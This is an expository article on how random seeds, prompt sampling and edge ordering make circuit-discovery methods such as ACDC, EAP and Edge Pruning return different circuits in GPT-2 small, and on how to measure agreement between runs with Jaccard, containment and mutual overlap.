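# Variation across random seeds in circuit and subnetwork discovery

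## What circuit discovery does and why repeated runs matter

Circuit discovery is a group of methods for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms a person can follow. A researcher picks a narrow task that a language model does well, then searches for a circuit, a small subset of the model's components and connections that does the task nearly as well as the whole model. The result can depend on the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) and on which prompts the researcher sampled, so a second run may return a different circuit. How much researchers can learn about the model from a single circuit then depends on how the two circuits differ.

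The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A model could do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced, by hand and over many experiments, a circuit of 26 components that roughly follows this procedure. Some detect the repeated name, some steer later components away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

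Later methods automate that search. New methods still start with GPT-2 small, though it is tiny by present standards. *MechRL* (2026), for example, trains a reinforcement-learning agent to remove connections from the model.

### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, like most current language models, and has twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. Each of these components reads the sum of everything written before it and adds its own output to that running sum, called the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, each term in it can be treated as a separate connection, or edge, from the component that wrote it to the component that reads it. The components and edges form the model's computational graph, and a circuit is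 a subset of that graph connecting the input to the output.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This figure depends on the usual convention of giving each of an attention head's three inputs (query, key and value) its own set of incoming edges. With layers numbered from 0, a head in layer $l$ can read from the input embedding and the 13 components of each earlier layer, so each of its inputs has $1 + 13l$ sources. Over all twelve layers, that makes 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 run into MLP layers and 157 into the output. If each head had a single input, the model would have only 11,611 edges, so a percentage of edges kept means little without knowing which graph the researcher used.

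### Switching edges off

To run a circuit, the researcher leaves the model's weights alone and switches off every edge outside the circuit. This is ablation, and it requires a decision about what a switched-off edge should deliver instead of its normal value. The options in common use are zero, an average over many prompts, or the value the edge has on a different prompt. For the last option, which researchers call interchange ablation or patching, each prompt needs a corrupted partner. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" in an IOI sentence to a third name, such as "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. If $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, then component $v$ receives

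$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\right],$$

where $i_e$ is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is the model on the corrupted one.

Researchers disagree about zero ablation. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, which they suggested might be because later components rely on an input's average value as a constant, and zero ablation removes that too. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but lose the information about which name repeats. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, favor zero ablation. They found that an edge's value on an IOI prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with its value on the corrupted version (1 means the same direction), against 0.597 with its value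 on an unrelated sentence. They take this to mean that a patched edge still carries most of what it carried before, so patching is too lenient a test.

That measurement is less damaging than it looks, because two prompts that differ by one name should produce similar activations, and the small remaining difference may be just the part the task needs. Interchange ablation finds the edges that carry the difference between two prompts, while zero ablation finds a set of edges that can do the task on their own. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, use a separate word, "sheaf", for a circuit that passes the second, stricter test.

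### Scoring what remains

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. There are at least three ways to measure it for IOI.

Logit difference is the oldest of these measures. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word before converting scores into probabilities, and the measure subtracts the score of "John" from the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 for the full GPT-2 small. Their circuit came within 0.46 of that, so they credited it with 87% of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues rescale the measure to compare tasks. If the full model gets $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, a circuit that gets $m$ has faithfulness $(m-b')/(b-b')$, and the best value is 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports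 the distance from 1 as unfaithfulness, so lower is better.

KL divergence compares the model's whole probability distribution over next words, $p$, with the circuit's, $q$. It is $\sum_y p(y)\log\left(p(y)/q(y)\right)$, which equals zero only when the two match. It works for any task without a hand-picked pair of answers. Yu and colleagues object that it penalises a circuit for errors on words unrelated to the task, and they prefer accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one.

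Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure how strongly a circuit favors the correct answer. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.5 on every prompt would have perfect accuracy but only about 14% of the model's average logit difference.

These numbers mean little without the circuit's size, because a circuit containing the whole model would be perfectly faithful. Sparsity is the share of edges the search has removed. At 99% sparsity, a circuit in GPT-2 small keeps about 325 of the 32,491 edges. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance, which is roughly what researchers in the field hope to find.

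### Three kinds of search

Testing every possible subset of 32,491 edges is out of the question, so every method takes a shortcut.

The most direct shortcut is to remove edges one at a time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges in turn, replacing the value each edge carries with the one from the corrupted prompt and measuring how much the KL divergence from the full model rises. If the rise is below a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently removes the edge; otherwise it keeps it. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, so it captures some interaction between edges, but it has to run the model again for every edge it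 tests.

Attribution methods estimate all of those effects at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's value from the clean prompt to the corrupted one by the gradient of the task measure with respect to that edge. The gradient is the rate at which the measure responds to a small change, so the product is a linear estimate of the effect of fully replacing the edge's value. EAP scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, averages the scores over prompts, and keeps the top $k$ edges. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP also fails when the task measure is KL divergence, because its gradient is zero at the unmodified model.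 Hanna and colleagues addressed both problems with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on a straight line between the corrupted and the clean input.

Learned-mask methods turn the search into a training problem. They give each candidate part a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjust these values by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay frozen. The loss rewards faithfulness and penalizes every part kept. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, masked weights, neurons or layers to find out what linguistic knowledge a model already held, and Conmy and colleagues adapted their method to circuits. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, masked edges. During training, an edge with a mask value between 0 and 1 delivers a blend of its clean and corrupted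 values, and at the end a cutoff rounds every mask value to 0 or 1. DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, can mask weights and edges together. It uses zero ablation and adds a third term to the loss, which pushes the model towards guessing when the circuit is removed. On IOI it found a circuit with 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights that chose the right name every time. Under the same test, an ACDC circuit with 2.45% of the edges scored 51.6%, which is about chance, but ACDC had searched under a different ablation, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. All of these methods draw random noise for the mask during training, so the optimization follows a different path with each seed.

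Run time matters to anyone planning several runs. Bhaskar and colleagues timed one method of each kind on 200 IOI prompts, using one Nvidia H100 processor and about 96.6% sparsity. ACDC took a little over five hours (18,783 seconds) and had a KL divergence of 0.92, Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and had 0.25, and EAP took 21 seconds and had 3.47. Picking one of the two names at random would give 0.69. These measurements come from the Edge Pruning team itself and leave out EAP-IG. Still, repeating an attribution method takes very little time, while ten runs of ACDC would take more than two days.

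### Two questions for a second run

Two searches for an IOI circuit that differ only in their seed can agree in score, in edges, or in both. They agree in score if the two circuits are equally faithful at about the same sparsity. Agreement in edges means that the circuits contain the same edges, and the usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both.

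Agreement in faithfulness does not guarantee that circuits overlap, or vice versa. Wang and colleagues give a toy example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either does. A search could return either circuit and be perfectly faithful, though the two share no edges. Conversely, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both shared most of their components with reference circuits from direct interventions, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. A circuit can miss very little and still lose a connection that the task depends on. In practice, faithfulness and overlap often differ. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 seeds, faithfulness was nearly constant but the circuits only partly overlapped.

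Whether agreement in score or in components matters more depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants to explain the model needs agreement in score first, because an unfaithful circuit doesn't accurately represent how the model behaves. But an explanation also identifies parts. The account of IOI in GPT-2 small assigns jobs to particular heads, and it would be weaker if an equally faithful run kept different ones. Chen and colleagues point out that much of the literature speaks of "the" subgraph responsible for a behaviour, as if there were only one. Agreement in score supports only the claim that some small part of the model is sufficient for the task.

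Editing a model based on a discovered circuit can fail if the search missed important edges. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Someone using a circuit without those backups to edit the model would have removed the apparent mechanism but not the behaviour. If two runs return equally faithful circuits with different edges, that is a sign of the same problem, which researchers can notice before changing the model. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that improved a model's performance on a task by steering its circuit, but they doubt that anyone can reliably predict the result on prompts phrased in ways the search didn't cover.

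An auditor may want to predict a model's failures or check someone else's claim about it. The nearest thing to an audit in the IOI work is a test that Wang and colleagues built from their circuit. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control that added another mention of the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that a person could have found these prompts without the circuit. The test also needed only a correct hint from the circuit, which an auditor could check on the full model. A claim that a model does not use a particular edge is much harder to check. A faithful circuit without that edge shows only that the task can be done without it, and the next run may include it. Similar scores across runs cannot settle such a claim.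 Even if many runs agree in leaving the edge out, this supports the claim only to the extent that the search would have found the edge if the model used it.

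## Where randomness enters a search

If two runs of a search on the same model return different circuits, something else must have differed between the runs. It may be a random draw or an arbitrary choice by the researcher, such as which attention head to test first. Some of these choices affect every method, and others affect only one kind of search.

| Source of variation | Learned masks | ACDC | EAP and EAP-IG |
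|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the search uses | yes | yes | yes |
| Which corrupted prompt goes with each clean one | yes, unless ablating with zeros | yes, unless ablating with zeros | yes |
| Starting values of the mask | yes, if random | no | no |
| Noise in the mask | at every training step | no | no |
| Order of the minibatches | yes | no | no |
| Dropout | if left on | if left on | if left on |
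| Order in which the search tests edges | no | yes | no |
| Final cutoff | rounding of the mask | threshold $\tau$ | number of edges $k$ |

Unlike the other rows, the cutoff in the last row is usually not random. It matters because it turns small differences in score into the presence or absence of an edge.

Randomness first enters a search through the choice of prompts. For their IOI experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues drew 200 prompts at random for the search and another 200 for validation, and used 36,084 for testing. A different draw would have changed the names, places and objects in the search prompts, and the mix of the 30 sentence templates. They also created each prompt's corrupted partner by filling the same template with the names from another randomly chosen example. A prompt containing "Mary and John" might therefore get a partner containing "Sally" in one run and "Peter" in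 the next, which would slightly change the value carried by every ablated edge. Zero ablation avoids this second draw because it needs no partner.

### Noise in a learned mask

Learned-mask methods train a number $\theta$ for each edge instead of adjusting its mask value directly. This number controls how likely the edge is to be open, and at every training step the program draws a new mask value from a distribution that depends on $\theta$.

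Cao and colleagues use the hard concrete distribution, which they took from earlier work on sparse networks. The program draws a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{U}{1-U} + \theta}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function and $z$ is the mask value. The constant $\beta$, called the temperature, controls how strongly $s$ tends towards 0 or 1; a lower temperature makes extreme values more common. The second formula stretches $s$ to the interval from $-0.1$ to $1.1$ and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1. Without the stretch, $z$ could get close to 0 or 1 but never reach them, so no edge would ever be completely off during training.

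With $\theta = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$, the mask is exactly 0 when $s$ is at most $1/12$, which requires $\log(U/(1-U)) \le -\tfrac{2}{3}\log 11 \approx -1.60$, or $U$ below about 0.168. By symmetry, it is exactly 1 when $U$ is above about 0.832. The edge is fully off in about 17% of draws, fully on in another 17%, and delivers a blend of its normal and ablated values in the remaining 66%. At $\theta = 2$ it is fully off in about 3% of draws and fully on in 60%, and at $\theta = 5$ it is fully on in 97%. The noise has the most influence while $\theta$ is near 0, before training has favoured keeping or removing the edge.

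Edge Pruning uses the same kind of mask, but Bhaskar and colleagues print the formula differently. They multiply the noise term by $1/\beta$, set $1/\beta$ to $2/3$, and then add the trainable number without dividing it. Taken literally, this formula makes the noise much weaker. With the trainable number at 0, only about 2.7% of draws are exactly 0. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which version the code uses, since the two add quite different amounts of randomness.

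DiscoGP uses a Gumbel-sigmoid mask. As Chen and colleagues write it, each edge has a trainable number $l$, and the program draws two uniform numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ to compute

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, not ACDC's threshold. The noise has the same distribution as $\log(U/(1-U))$. DiscoGP then sets the mask to 1 if $s$ is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, instead of stretching and clipping $s$. It uses the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the mask were $s$ itself. Every training step therefore runs a circuit in which each edge is fully open or fully closed. The chance that an edge is open is $\sigma(l)$, whatever the temperature, so an edge with $l = 0$ is open half the time and an edge with $l = 2$ about 88% of the time.

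### How early noise picks a winner

This noise can determine which of two interchangeable edges ends up in the circuit. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information, and the model does the task as long as either is open. A simple loss for this case is $(1-z_A)(1-z_B)$ plus a penalty for each edge equal to the probability that its mask is non-zero. The first term is zero when at least one edge is fully open. Both edges use hard concrete masks with $\beta = 2/3$ and start at $\theta = 0$.

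Suppose the first draw gives $U = 0.7$ for A and $U = 0.3$ for B, so the mask values are about 0.84 and 0.16. Opening A further would still lower the loss considerably, because B is nearly closed (the derivative with respect to $z_A$ is $-0.84$), while opening B further would hardly lower it, because A is nearly open (the derivative with respect to $z_B$ is $-0.16$). In terms of $\theta$, the task loss pushes A towards opening with strength 0.26 and B with strength 0.05, both approximate, while the penalty pushes each towards closing with strength 0.14. So $\theta_A$ rises and $\theta_B$ falls. At the next step A is more likely to be the more open of the two, which on average favours A again. If the two draws had been swapped, $\theta_B$ would have risen and $\theta_A$ fallen.

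A later draw can reverse a small lead from the first step. The penalty is also weaker at the start of a real search. Cao and colleagues leave it at zero for the first quarter of training and raise it over the next half, and Edge Pruning raises its target sparsity gradually over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. With no penalty, both edges in the example would rise at first, but A would rise faster, and B would probably be the one to fall once the penalty grew. The learning rate also affects how quickly an edge settles. Bhaskar and colleagues used 0.8 for most of their GPT-2 runs with the Adam optimiser, which makes each step roughly that long when successive gradients agree. A few similar steps can therefore take an edge from undecided to mostly open.

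Without noise, edges A and B would get identical gradients at every step if they started with identical values. They would stay tied, and the final cutoff would keep both or neither. For the search to return only one of them, something arbitrary has to break the tie.

Random starting values can do this before training begins. The order of the prompts can also do it, if the two edges are only nearly interchangeable and some prompts favour one of them. On GPT-2, Edge Pruning processes 32 prompts per step for 3,000 steps, or about 480 passes over a set of 200 prompts. Over that many passes, the effect of order should partly average out, although the earliest batches still come when the mask is easiest to change. On CodeLlama-13B, a language model about 100 times larger, Bhaskar and colleagues used one prompt per step for 6,000 steps. With 3,840 training prompts, the search used each one less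 than twice on average, and each gradient depended on a single prompt.

Dropout, which sets a random share of a network's activations to zero during training, is another possible source. It helps when training a model, but Bhaskar and colleagues turned it off for their search because it made the optimization noisy. Cao and colleagues kept it, at a rate of 10%, in a small classifier that had its own starting weights and was trained alongside the mask for some of their tasks. Conmy and colleagues left the classifier out when they adapted the method to circuits, which removed both sources of randomness.

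Edge Pruning has a second set of masks, one for each component, and keeps an edge only if its own mask and the mask of the component it comes from are both open. Bhaskar and colleagues added the component masks because high sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone. Closing the mask of a first-layer attention head in GPT-2 small removes all 409 of its outgoing edges, so two runs that differ in only a few component masks can produce circuits that differ in many edges.

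### Rounding the mask

For the final rounding, Bhaskar and colleagues average all the mask values and treat the result as the share of entries to keep. They then run a binary search, repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds, to find one that rounds that share up to 1. A fixed threshold of 0.5 could leave a circuit of quite a different size from the training target. If the edge masks in GPT-2 small averaged 0.03, for example, they would look for the threshold that keeps about 975 of the 32,491 edges (ignoring the component masks). The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. A user who wants an exact sparsity can choose the threshold to match it.

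This rounding procedure has no random step, but its result depends on the whole mask. An edge with a value of 0.4 is kept in a run where the threshold is 0.35 and dropped in one where it is 0.45, even though its value is the same in both. Edges near the threshold are therefore the most likely to change between runs. Before comparing two circuits, it is worth checking the values before rounding. An edge with values of 0.41 and 0.39 in two runs is a different kind of disagreement from an edge with values of 1 and 0, although both count as one differing edge.

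### Methods without random noise

ACDC samples no noise and trains no parameters, so given the same model, prompt pairs and threshold, it makes the same decisions every time, provided it tests the edges in the same order. Conmy and colleagues call this order a hyperparameter. Searching backward through the model fixes part of the order, but the heads within a layer run in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues went from higher-numbered heads to lower ones, while Chen and colleagues describe the default as lower to higher, so a reproduction should state the order it used.

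The order in which ACDC tests edges matters because it never puts an edge back. Suppose again that either edge A or edge B is enough. If ACDC tests A first, the KL divergence hardly rises because B is still there, so ACDC removes A. Removing B would then raise the divergence sharply, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. ACDC therefore keeps the edge it tests last, whereas a learned mask tends to keep the one that got an early lead. The order can also affect edges that are not interchangeable, if their effect is close to the threshold and depends on what the search has already removed.

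Chen and colleagues measured this effect by running ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small with a threshold of 0.00398, changing only the order of the attention heads within each layer, which doesn't change what the model computes. With interchange ablation, the circuits had 353 edges on average and picked the right name on 90.75% of prompts. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 (about 29%) appeared in every circuit. With zero ablation, the circuits had 2,195 edges on average and an accuracy of 87.5%, and only 302 of the 6,951 edges in their union (about 4%) appeared in every circuit.

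Chen and colleagues do not give the number of runs for these results, which makes the percentages hard to compare with others, because each added run can only shrink the set of edges common to all circuits and enlarge the union. The zero-ablation results must come from at least four runs, because three circuits of average size with 302 edges in common could cover at most about 5,980 different edges. Even so, the experiment shows that ACDC's output depends heavily on an arbitrary setting. A researcher who ran it twice with the default order would get the same circuit both times and might wrongly conclude that the result was stable.

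The choice of score can make the search more dependent on order. Conmy and colleagues tried a version of ACDC that aimed to match the full model's logit difference instead of minimising KL divergence. In one run of an early version on IOI, the remaining circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with roughly 3.6 for the full model. When the circuit's logit difference is above the full model's, removing a helpful edge brings it closer to the target, so ACDC discards the edge. ACDC keeps the same edge if it comes up while the logit difference is below the target. Conmy and colleagues report that this led to inconsistencies between runs. KL divergence avoids this problem because it cannot fall below its target of zero.

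EAP and EAP-IG score every edge on the unpruned model, so the order of the edges doesn't affect the results. Once the researcher has chosen the prompts, their corrupted partners and $k$, no random choices remain. But the prompts are often a random sample. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in IOI prompts, EAP returned different circuits. They also describe EAP as sensitive to batching, the way the program groups prompts for processing. Batching shouldn't matter if every prompt has equal weight in the average, but a program that averages each batch and then averages the batches gives extra weight to prompts in a short final batch.

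A deterministic method returns the same circuit each time the same command is run, but it can still return a different one after a change that should be irrelevant. For ACDC and EAP, changing the seed may have no effect unless the researcher's code uses the seed to set the head order or choose the prompts.

### What "seed" refers to

"We repeated the search with ten seeds" can describe several different experiments. In a learned-mask method, the seed usually controls the mask's starting values and the noise during training, and may also control the order of the prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues describe their 12 seeds as different random initializations of the masks. Chen and colleagues use "random init" for their repeated DiscoGP runs, but also list the noise at each step as a source of randomness. In the same paper, ACDC's random seeds change the order of the heads. For EAP, where the names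 in the prompts vary, a seed would determine the data.

These experiments measure different things. If only the mask noise changes, disagreement comes from the optimization, because the model, prompts and objective stay the same. If the prompts change, the search solves a slightly different problem each time, and some disagreement may reflect real differences between the samples. A method that is very stable in the first test could still be unstable in the second. EAP, for example, has no mask noise, so it would get a perfect score in the first test regardless of how much its results change with new prompts.

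"Seed" can also mean the seed used to train the model. A language model starts from random weights and sees its training data in a random order, so training it again with another seed produces a different model. Comparing circuits from the two models tests whether both learned to do the task in the same way. It does not test whether the search is stable, because the search was run on two different networks.

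Comparing the edges of circuits from two separately trained models requires first matching the models' heads by what they do. Heads in the same layer start out interchangeable, so head 7 in layer 10 of one model has no particular connection to head 7 in layer 10 of the other. Two models could use the same algorithm with differently numbered heads, and their circuits would have almost no edges in common by name. The problem is smaller when both models are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, since the copies begin with the same heads in the same places. Even then, a difference between the two circuits could come from the fine-tuning or from the search, and researchers need to repeat the search within each copy to separate the two effects.

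Cao and colleagues ran a related comparison on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They searched the trained model for subnetworks that perform linguistic tasks, then searched a version with the weights of all layers above the word embeddings reset to random values. On dependency parsing, the task of identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on, the score was 86.9 for the trained model and 54.3 for the reset one. The weights the search kept were concentrated in particular layers of the trained model but spread evenly over the reset one. This is good evidence that the search found something BERT had learned, but it doesn't show whether a second search of the same trained BERT would have kept the same weights.

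### Isolating one source

To find out how much a single source contributes, a researcher has to vary it while holding the others constant. One overall seed is a poor tool for this, because it changes everything at once. It can also link sources that ought to be separate. If a program uses the same stream of random numbers to choose prompts and then to draw mask noise, going from 200 prompts to 400 changes the noise as well. The following procedure avoids this:

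1. Give each source its own seed: choice of prompts, pairing with corrupted prompts, starting mask, mask noise, minibatch order and, for ACDC, head order. Save the chosen prompt pairs to a file, so that every run and every method can use exactly the same ones.
2. Run the search twice with all of these seeds unchanged. The two circuits should be identical. If they aren't, something is still varying, such as dropout or the order in which a graphics processor adds up numbers, and later comparisons will include it.
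3. Change one seed over several runs and keep the rest as they were. For mask noise, this means keeping the prompts and starting mask and drawing a new sequence of noise each time. Switching the noise off would test a different method. Save the mask values or edge scores before the cutoff as well as the finished circuits.
4. Go back to the original settings and do the same for the next source.
5. Repeat at least part of the experiment from a different baseline, for example with another set of prompts. Mask noise may have little effect on one sample and a large effect on another, and a single baseline cannot show this.
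6. Finally, vary all the sources together. The separate effects need not add up to the total, because one source can change how much another matters.

Every run should use the same stated rule for the cutoff. Keeping a fixed number of edges makes the circuits equal in size, while a fixed threshold adds size as another difference between runs. Bhaskar and colleagues measured 46 minutes per run for Edge Pruning on 200 IOI prompts, so ten runs for each of four sources would take about 31 hours on one H100. If that is too long, the mask noise and the choice of prompts should be separated first, since the noise concerns the search and the prompts concern the data.

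## Measuring how far two runs agree

For two circuits $A$ and $B$, each a set of edges, the pairwise Jaccard index is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index ranges from 0, for circuits with no common edge, to 1, for identical circuits. In between, it is lower than the fraction of edges the two circuits share. Two circuits of 1,000 edges that share 500 have an index of 500/1,500, or 0.33, and would need to share 667 to reach 0.5. For circuits of equal size, an index of $J$ means that each contains a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of the other's edges.

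Researchers with more than two runs usually average the index over all pairs (12 runs make 66 pairs), but the average may not resemble any of the pairs. Suppose ten runs return one circuit five times and a completely different one the other five times. Of the 45 pairs, 20 have an index of 1 and 25 have an index of 0, so the mean is 0.44. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) report the variance of the index as well as its mean, and for GPT-2 small they sometimes found several peaks in its distribution. They note that several valid circuits could cause this, but so could a few edges close to the cutoff. Plotting the index for every pair shows such peaks and needs no extra runs.

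The index also gives every edge the same weight. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits of about 250 edges for subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet") with a circuit built from direct interventions. The EAP circuit shared more edges with the intervention-based circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was much less faithful, probably because it lacked the edge from the input embedding to the first MLP layer. They suggest weighting each edge by its score, which would require researchers to publish those scores.

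Measured agreement also depends on whether a paper compares edges or whole components. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks and found an index of at least 0.25 for components but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges.

### The chance level

Some overlap would occur even if both circuits were random. If each has $k$ edges out of $E$, an edge in one has a probability of $k/E$ of being in the other, so they share $k^2/E$ edges on average. The expected index is then about

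$$\frac{k^2/E}{2k - k^2/E} = \frac{k}{2E-k}.$$

Two circuits of 1,000 edges, each drawn at random from the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, share about 31 edges on average. This gives a Jaccard similarity of about 1,000/63,982, or 0.016. The similarity expected by chance falls to about 0.005 for circuits with 1% of the edges and rises to about 0.33 for circuits with half of them.

Hanna and colleagues test overlap with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random circuits of the same sizes would share at least as many edges. This test is easy to pass. For two random circuits of 1,000 edges, the number of shared edges has a standard deviation of only about 5, so sharing 50 would be highly significant even though the index would be 0.026. A circuit for a different task is a more demanding baseline. Hanna and colleagues often found an index of 0.05 to 0.15 between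 tasks, which is well above chance, and two runs on the same task should agree by more than that.

Dividing the observed index by the chance level creates another problem, because the chance level depends on circuit size. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, fine-tuned language models so that a behaviour would run through fewer edges, then compared the resulting circuits across three seeds. The median index was 0.53 for IOI and 0.76 for completing Python documentation, which were 205 and 45 times the chance level. Dividing by chance makes the IOI circuits look far more stable, despite their lower index, because they were much smaller (a median of 38 edges against 497) and so had a tiny chance level.

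### Circuit size and containment

Quite different pairs of circuits can have a Jaccard index of 0.5. Two 1,000-edge circuits that share two thirds of their edges have this index, as does a 500-edge circuit paired with a 1,000-edge circuit that contains it. Two three-edge circuits that share two edges also have an index of 0.5, since there are four distinct edges between them.

Containment identifies the nested case. It is the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger:

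$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

For the 500-edge circuit inside the 1,000-edge one, containment is 1. The two runs agree on which edges matter most and differ only in how many they keep. The Jaccard index cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger, which is a severe limit when the method determines the circuit size. Senthil Kumar's three IOI circuits for one 3-billion-parameter model ranged from 8 to 267 edges, so the index for the smallest and largest could not exceed 0.03 even if the largest contained every edge of the smallest.

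Containment has the opposite weakness. A very large circuit contains most of any other, and the whole model contains every circuit. A 10,000-edge circuit in GPT-2 small would contain 31% of any smaller one by chance. It therefore helps to report both the share of $A$ inside $B$ and the share of $B$ inside $A$. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for circuits that copy rare or common words. The rare-word circuits were mostly larger, and they contained a larger share of the common-word circuits' edges than the common-word circuits contained of theirs. The Jaccard index cannot show this difference because it is symmetric.

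Small circuits need a different allowance because swapping one edge lowers their index more. If two circuits of $k$ edges differ by one swap, their index is $(k-1)/(k+1)$. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A circuit of nine edges or fewer would miss that threshold if every pair of runs differed by one such swap. When they searched a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 for IOI circuits with seven different settings, six of the seven circuits had fewer than ten edges.

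One remedy is to compare circuits at several fixed sizes. Wu and colleagues plot the pairwise index against the number of edges kept, and the chance level can go on the same plot. Pooling different sizes can even reverse a result. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) turned each IOI circuit into a short statement about how the model works. With all sizes pooled, two discovered circuits yielded different statements 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of matching sizes. With size held fixed, discovered circuits differed less often than random ones, at 27% compared with 42%. The pooled comparison made discovered circuits look less stable because every random circuit above a certain size yielded the same statement.

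### Pairwise and mutual overlap

Mutual overlap is the number of edges that several circuits all share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For two circuits it equals the Jaccard index, and adding circuits from more runs can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

Suppose every run keeps the same 200 edges and draws another 800 at random from a pool of 4,000. Any two runs share the 200 fixed edges and, on average, $800 \times 800/4{,}000 = 160$ of the others. Together they contain about $2{,}000 - 360 = 1{,}640$ distinct edges, so the expected pairwise Jaccard index is about 360/1,640, or 0.22.

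Over 20 runs, almost no edge from the pool appears every time, so the number common to all runs stays at 200. A given pool edge has a $0.8^{20}$ chance, or about 0.012, of appearing in none of the runs, so nearly all 4,000 appear at least once. The union has about 4,154 edges, which makes the mutual overlap 200/4,154, or 0.05. Mutual overlap would be 0.07 after five runs, while the expected pairwise index stays at 0.22 regardless of the number of runs.

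The pairwise overlap of 0.22 and the mutual overlap of 0.05 therefore describe the same search. A reader who compared one paper's pairwise figure with another's mutual figure could conclude that one method was four times as stable when the two were identical. Chen and colleagues, who measure mutual overlap over 20 runs, warn that a pairwise overlap of about 20% can be mistaken for stability when there are only a few seeds. The example supports their warning, since four fifths of each circuit is random. A mutual overlap of 0.05 can also mislead, because a reader may not realize that a fifth of every circuit stays the same across runs.

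Mutual overlap is also sensitive to a single failed run. If one of the 20 circuits shared no edges with the rest, mutual overlap would fall to zero, while the mean pairwise index would fall by only a tenth, to 0.20. Reports of mutual overlap should therefore include the number of runs, the average circuit size and the two edge counts used to calculate the ratio.

### How often each edge appears

Selection frequency is the share of runs in which an edge appears. In the example, 200 edges have a frequency of 1 and the other 4,000 have frequencies around 0.2. A histogram would show these two groups, which can't be seen from either overlap figure. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, reports selection frequencies across seeds along with the mean pairwise index, and uses the frequencies to identify which types of edge make circuits less stable.

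With few runs, an edge can have a high frequency by chance. Each of the 4,000 pool edges has a 0.2 chance of appearing in a given run, so about 32 of them ($4{,}000 \times 0.2^3$) would appear in all of three runs and look as reliable as the fixed edges. With five runs, only one or two would appear in all of them.

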